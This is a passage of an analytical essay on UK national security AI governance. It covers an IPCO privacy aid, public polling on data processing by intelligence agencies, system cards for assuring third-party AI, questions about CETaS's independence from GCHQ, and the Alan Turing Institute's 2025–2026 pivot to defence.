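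CETaS experts helped to develop the aid, as IPCO (2025) announced, and Calder chairs the panel that published it, so it is hardly an independent endorsement. The aid is neither the legal test nor IPCO policy. Computer Weekly reported that the aid was meant for the police, the intelligence services and around 600 other bodies, and that panel members had taken part in AI workshops at GCHQ. The agencies have therefore had a chance to learn about the framework, but there appears to be no public record of one using it to approve, change or reject a tool.

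### What the public said

Janjeva and colleagues had also recommended regular surveys of what people consider intrusive. Two years later, *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) reported on a poll and a citizens' panel of 33 people. Savanta, the polling company, questioned 3,035 UK adults online on 31 October and in November 2024, and weighted the results to represent the adult population (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). It separately polled 519 people aged 18 to 24. The total of 3,554 in some reports combines the two groups, but the main percentages describe the representative sample.

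Most of the figures below come from Northumbria University's *Study identifies attitudes towards personal data processing for national security*. The exact figure for terrorism comes from Biometric Update's *8 in 10 Brits support biometrics, personal data collection for national security*.

| Purpose for which agencies would process personal data | Support |
|---|---|
| Investigating terrorism and serious crime | 79% |
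| Detecting foreign government spies | 75% |
| Investigating a crime to which a suspect may have a connection | 69% |
| Shaping the agencies' long-term strategies and policies | About half |
| Creating automated tools to predict behaviour | 42% |
| Sharing with commercial organisations | Less than a third |

Another 28% opposed using personal data to train a new predictive tool. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reported that only one person in ten supported such tools. That is hard to reconcile with the 42% figure unless the one in ten includes only people who strongly supported them.

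The poll also asked about the agencies' use of different kinds of data, such as private messages, medical records and public social media posts. More than 20% opposed the use of every kind, including public posts. Half of people aged 18 to 34 supported the use of public posts, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over.

Neither the poll nor the panel gave any sign that the public finds automated processing inherently more or less intrusive than human processing. This weakens the argument that mass screening is acceptable because people mind machines less. It doesn't prove that the two are equally intrusive. Oswald told Computer Weekly that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if no one sees it.

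High approval in the poll cannot establish whether a particular use is proportionate, because the poll covered broad purposes and the legal test concerns a specific measure and its alternatives. The questions about kinds of data concerned "a person of interest", so the answers have some bearing on the 100 people in the invented case but very little on the 9,999. The right to privacy is also meant to protect individuals even when a majority is content for them to be watched.

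The wording of the survey questions could also make a large difference. For example, the invented tool can truthfully be described as 99% accurate, or as flagging people of whom 99% are of no interest. A pollster who used the first description would probably find much more support than one who used the second. Northumbria University summarises the questions without quoting them.

Of those polled, 61% said they understood the agencies' work "slightly" or "not at all", and 7% said "a lot". Powell and colleagues expect more information about oversight to increase trust, and some members of the citizens' panel were reassured when they heard about it. But Computer Weekly reported that people became more concerned when they learned what the agencies do, such as collecting facial recognition data. A public information campaign that explained the oversight but not the surveillance might raise people's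 trust without improving their understanding.

Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the discussion at which the researchers presented the survey. He warned that AI could extend investigations to "far more individuals than was ever previously possible", with consequences for privacy and proportionality. In the invented case, if the agency screened ten million people instead of one million, and the extra nine million included nobody of interest, the tool would still find 99 of the right people but would wrongly flag 99,999. Because the tool's error rate would be unchanged and each search would cost very little, the agency might feel little pressure to stop.

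### When the agency buys the tool

All these calculations require the agency to know how often its tool makes mistakes. If a company built the tool, the error rate may come from that company. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, examined this problem between June and September 2023 through a literature review, 28 interviews with people from government, industry and academia, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They count a system as third-party AI if any part of its design, development or deployment happens outside the organisation that will use it. Such systems range from bespoke tools to commercial language models.

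Buying AI can save money and may be the only way to get the most advanced systems, but the agency did not see how the developers made their choices. It often has less technical knowledge than the supplier, which may have commercial reasons to withhold information. It can also be unclear which of them is responsible for safety checks. Suppliers have suppliers of their own, so even the company that signs the contract may not know where all the training data came from. One interviewee called the origin of data the "biggest issue". An attacker could have planted misleading examples in the data, and a buyer who cannot trace its origin will struggle to find them.

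Powell and Oswald want the supplier and the agency to compile the evidence together in a system card. It starts with a summary and then records:

- what the system is for and how it complies with the law
- who contributed to it, along the whole supply chain
- how well it performs and how secure it is
- the ethical considerations
- what the agency and supplier need to revisit over the system's life.

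The card is supposed to show that the system does what the supplier promises and nothing it shouldn't, that it fits the agency's values, and that it suits the particular job. Separate guidance would explain what evidence is good enough and list approved tests and standards. The agency's own decision-makers would then review the completed card, which requires technical, legal and ethical expertise. Powell and Oswald recommend investing in those skills and getting support from government centres such as the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.

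A card could supply much of the information that the privacy framework calls for. If the false alarm rate was 1% on the supplier's data but 2% on the agency's, the hypothetical tool would wrongly flag 19,998 people instead of 9,999. A reviewer should therefore ask whose records the supplier used for testing, and the agency should repeat the test on its own records.

A supplier can still leave out whatever it doesn't want the agency to know. Powell and Oswald found that worries about copyright and intellectual property were already stopping suppliers from being fully open about their data. They propose contract clauses that would require more disclosure. These should help when an agency commissions a tool and can take its business elsewhere, but much less when it wants a popular commercial model, whose developer may have plenty of other customers and can refuse. A contract also can't make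 a company disclose information it never had.

Powell and Oswald say an agency that has no relationship with the supplier must gather and assess the evidence itself. It can measure error rates and look for security weaknesses, but tests are unlikely to reveal the full origin of the training data or who else uses the model. A gap in the card is a good reason to limit what the tool may do. An agency might accept an undocumented model for translating public web pages, but not for deciding whose private records an officer reads.

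Suppliers also complain, fairly, that government has not been specific enough about the evidence it wants. The senior officials in CETaS's later exercise wanted more assurance about AI too. Firms in the assurance market that Knack, Shute and Ashurst studied in 2026 could supply skills that an agency lacks, but they would face the same secrecy unless suppliers gave them access.

Powell and Oswald illustrated their framework with hypothetical cases and recommended that agencies and suppliers try it on real systems, in place of the model cards (shorter documents describing a model) then in use. There appears to be no public record of an agency completing a system card or rejecting a product because of one, though either could have happened in secret. The Technology Advisory Panel's 2025 aid includes a question about outside suppliers' assurances, but it still directs users to "the model card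 and warrantry" for details of a model's training and testing.

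## Independence, criticism and the turn to defence since 2025

CETaS wants AI suppliers to document everyone who contributed to a system, and readers can reasonably ask CETaS to do the same for its own research. When the government announced the April 2024 report by Hughes and colleagues, it called CETaS "independent" and said in the same sentence that GCHQ and the JIO had commissioned the work.

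### What the government means by "independent"

CETaS is legally separate from GCHQ because it is part of the Turing, a charity with its own trustees. Ministers have called the whole institute "independent" in this legal sense. In September 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, explained in a written answer why UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research through councils such as EPSRC, had not investigated a whistleblower's complaint about the Turing. He said UKRI had passed the complaint to the Turing because it was "an independent organisation" that dealt with its own complaints (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

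The science department also calls the Turing independent, but it claims a say in what the institute does. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), a spokesperson argued that because the Turing relied heavily on public money, it was "fair that we have some kind of input on its future". The government can strongly influence what an institute studies even when the institute is independent in this sense.

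The 2024 report carries a disclaimer that all views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Turing "or any other organisation". This also leaves GCHQ free to ignore the recommendations. The disclaimer does not show who chose the report's question or who could change its text.

### The objection to commissioned research

GCHQ and the JIO asked how analysts should communicate AI-enriched intelligence to decision-makers. The question assumes that the agencies will use AI. Researchers who first asked whether AI belongs in intelligence assessment might have reached a conclusion the agencies liked less. In the foreword, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, Madeleine Alessandri, write that the agencies "must harness the potential of AI" or risk "drowning in data". The first key finding, that analysts who choose not to use AI risk breaching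 their professional standards, supports that position.

The client may also have influenced whom the researchers met. Hughes and colleagues thank "Claire and Ann" for "facilitating stakeholder engagement", which probably means helping to arrange access to officials. They don't say where the two worked. If Claire and Ann worked at GCHQ or the JIO, they could have favoured colleagues who were keen on AI, perhaps without meaning to.

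Six people gave feedback on an earlier draft. One was Sir David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and four others are identified only as Vivien, Rosie, Tom and Emily. Someone called Sam contributed "throughout the research". Like Adam C, some of these people may well have worked for the agencies, but readers cannot check this.

Even if a client agency doesn't interfere, researchers who hope for another commission and access to the same officials have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

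Hughes and colleagues write that AI "has been shown to be a crucial tool" for making intelligence analysis more productive and effective. This claim favours GCHQ's plans, and GCHQ or CETaS wrote or commissioned all four publications they cite for it. Two are from CETaS, and GCHQ's chief data scientist co-wrote one of those. The third, which Hughes and colleagues call an "independent review", is the RUSI study that GCHQ commissioned, and the fourth is GCHQ's own paper on AI. Neither CETaS piece tested the claim, so "has been shown" is too strong.

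### The reply, and how far it goes

The study would probably not have happened without GCHQ's help. Few intelligence officials will discuss their work with a stranger, and an academic without government backing would have struggled to get senior officials to take part in an exercise. GCHQ could also have run the study internally and kept the results secret, but CETaS published them, so anyone can object to them.

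The report also found that senior officials were uneasy in the exercise and that there was no agreed accreditation process. Findings like these are more believable because the agencies, as the client, had little reason to want them made public.

This is a good argument for letting GCHQ arrange access for researchers, but not for letting it choose the research question too. The same officials could have discussed whether some uses of AI should be off limits. Publication helps only with the reports that come out, and there appears to be no public list of commissions that CETaS turned down or completed without publishing.

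### Who pays, and who can change a draft

Hughes and colleagues credit the Turing's defence and security programme with supporting their research. GCHQ is a partner in that programme, so some GCHQ money may have reached CETaS through it. The acknowledgement gives no amount and does not separate GCHQ's contribution from those of the Ministry of Defence and other partners. It also covers only one report, so it does not show who funds CETaS as a whole.

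Some reviewers clearly saw a draft, but there appears to be no public statement of whether GCHQ or the JIO could demand changes or stop publication. Somebody probably checked the text for secrets, since intelligence staff were among the interviewees. Checking only for secrets need not compromise the research, but a right to alter its conclusions would. CETaS could settle the matter by stating in each commissioned report who proposed the question, who paid and how much, and what the client could change.

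Few named critics seem to have challenged the independence of CETaS itself, and no civil liberties group appears to have published such a critique. The staff, academics and politicians who criticised the Turing in 2025 were mostly concerned with how its leaders ran it and how far ministers should direct it.

### Peter Kyle's letter

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", which usually means technology a country can control without depending on foreign suppliers. He also wanted executives with a relevant background. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes him as writing that the institute's other work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

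The Turing could not easily refuse because it relied on government funding, including £100 million over five years awarded by the previous government in 2024. Kyle said it should keep receiving the money it needed to carry out its existing strategy, Turing 2.0, but that the government might review its longer-term funding the following year. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, his letter made further investment depend on the "delivery of the vision".

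Kyle also promised to maintain research funding from national security and defence for three years, increase the number of defence and national security staff "embedded within the ATI", and supply "refreshed high-quality research problems", as quoted in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025). The government would therefore provide money, staff and research questions, the main concerns of critics of commissioned research. Kyle's wording implies that some defence and security staff already worked inside the institute, but he did not say which agencies they came from, so this doesn't establish that GCHQ had seconded anyone.

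The Turing formally replied on 15 August. Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" the institute's defence work and called this "our duty", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They would continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI* reported that they had also set up a senior working group of government officials and Turing staff, which would meet regularly.

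### Staff and outside critics

The Turing was in trouble before Kyle's letter. At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in its leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that only 22 of the institute's 104 projects would continue. Cuts on that scale were announced three months before Kyle's letter, although UnHerd (2025) blamed the letter for an instruction to close most of the research. Kyle mainly changed the purpose of the work that remained.

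In 2025 employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the Turing's funding if it did not do more defence research. Whistleblowers also complained to the Charity Commission, accusing the institute's leaders of misusing public money and failing to fulfil its mission. Gurr told the BBC that a third party had investigated every concern and found "no substance" in any of them. *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities* (Horton, 2025) reported that the commission was still investigating in late October.

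UnHerd attributed the latest complaints to staff whose projects the institute had cut. People who may lose their jobs have a reason to attack management, but their complaints may still be valid, and the no-confidence letter came months before Kyle's letter.

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, saying the reorganisation was nearly finished and it was the "right time for new leadership". The same month, Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a cabinet reshuffle. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the narrower focus could exclude many academics. He thought the Turing might no longer be seen as the national institute for AI.

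Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objected to the institute doing little besides defence work, and to the government using defence as "cover for broader institutional failure". He did not think defence work was "inherently problematic", but argued that the country needed a body that could give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. His argument also applies to CETaS, which advises on the lawful and responsible use of AI by the agencies that the Turing is now under pressure to serve.

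Others wanted the government to go further. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called on ministers to have the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", as UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported. Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told the BBC that focusing on defence was a good idea because the country was in "an AI arms race". Palantir supplies data software to the UK's armed forces, so it has a commercial interest in military AI.

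### The October 2025 programme

By October 2025, when the Turing announced its new programme, it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. That total includes completed projects and spun-out ones that may continue elsewhere, so it overstates how much research was stopped.

The new defence mission was to develop AI tools that protect critical national infrastructure, such as energy, transport and utilities, from cyberattacks. The Turing also planned to work more closely with the security community on AI security, protective sensing and the assessment of strategic threats. It kept CETaS and its two defence research centres. The board had asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, how the institute could best support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence, and expected his recommendations in November.

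The institute kept some other research. It would work on faster forecasts of weather, oceans and sea ice, and on cutting emissions from transport, manufacturing and infrastructure. In health, it would develop "digital twins" of patients' hearts, computer models that doctors could use to plan treatment.

Research on digital society and policy had poorer prospects. Times Higher Education reported in September that the Turing's leaders had allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in it. CETaS also does policy research, but for security agencies, which may help explain why it survived.

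A member of the House of Lords asked the government how it would stop the new cyber-defence programme from taking money from the Turing's other AI research. Baroness Lloyd replied that health and the environment were still two of the institute's three "grand challenges", but she did not name any measure to protect their funding.

### The midterm review and a new chief executive

UKRI published a midterm review of the Turing on 2 April 2026, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). The reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but they judged the institute's value for money and its alignment with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the main recommendations are:

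- a "clear, single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- more open decisions about priorities, and stronger governance
- the return of external scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer engagement with key stakeholders, who would have representation on the board
- a way of measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

The recommendation on outside scrutiny implies that the previous arrangements had lapsed or weakened. Restoring them would help protect researchers from clients who dislike their conclusions. Giving stakeholders board seats could weaken that protection if the seats go to defence and security bodies, because the institute's clients would then help to govern it. UKRI does not specify which stakeholders it means.

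UKRI told the Turing to produce a plan with measures of success by September 2026 for independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress" and judged the institute to be on the right trajectory. The timing suggests that this review was all or part of the promised assessment. Progress from "not yet satisfactory" may still fall short of satisfactory, and better value for money doesn't necessarily mean better defence research.

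By then the institute's chief executive was George Williamson, who had the kind of background Kyle had asked for. He had previously run His Majesty's Government Communications Centre (HMGCC), which develops specialist tools and technologies for national security. HMGCC announced on 11 May 2026 that he had left to join the Turing. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* had reported in April that Gurr was leaving for the Competition and Markets Authority.

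It is less clear who succeeded Gurr and who now runs the defence work. In February 2024 the Turing appointed Tim Watson, a professor of cyber security, as one of four directors of science and innovation, according to Loughborough University's *Tim Watson named as Alan Turing Institute director*. Three directors left during the upheaval of 2025, and the institute has since created at least one post of "mission director".

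Recent job advertisements give some idea of the Alan Turing Institute's current work. In the summer of 2026 it was recruiting for the infrastructure programme, which builds on its AI for Cyber Defence centre. In October it advertised for someone to lead research on "sovereign" language models, which would reduce the UK's reliance on foreign models. The successful candidate would train and adapt models, and might have to apply the research in classified settings.

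The Alan Turing Institute's language-model advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, lists environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research as the institute's mission areas. The institute had therefore not given up all its work outside defence. Health is missing from the list, but one advertisement is weak evidence that the heart research has ended.

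### GCHQ's new centre in Manchester

In November 2026 GCHQ launched the Centre for Human-AI Research and Technology (CHART) with three universities in Greater Manchester. The Turing is a national partner. Researchers at the centre will study how people and AI can work together and aim to help shape national security and the future of work, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*.

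CETaS has studied the same subject since its 2022 work on what analysts need before they trust a model. Nobody appears to have reported a reduction in GCHQ's joint work with the Turing, although GCHQ's decision to set up a centre on that subject with other universities might suggest a move away from the institute. The Turing was already used to sharing this kind of research through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in November 2024 with more than £8 million. It was one of four delivery partners, alongside the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal (Horton, 2024, *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security*).

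CHART could complement CETaS if its researchers run experiments on how well people work with AI, since CETaS has relied mostly on interviews. It might also make critical findings easier to publish, because a university with thousands of students and many other funders is probably less vulnerable to GCHQ's displeasure than an institute whose future funding depends partly on its defence work. That advantage would shrink if GCHQ chose all the research questions in Manchester too.
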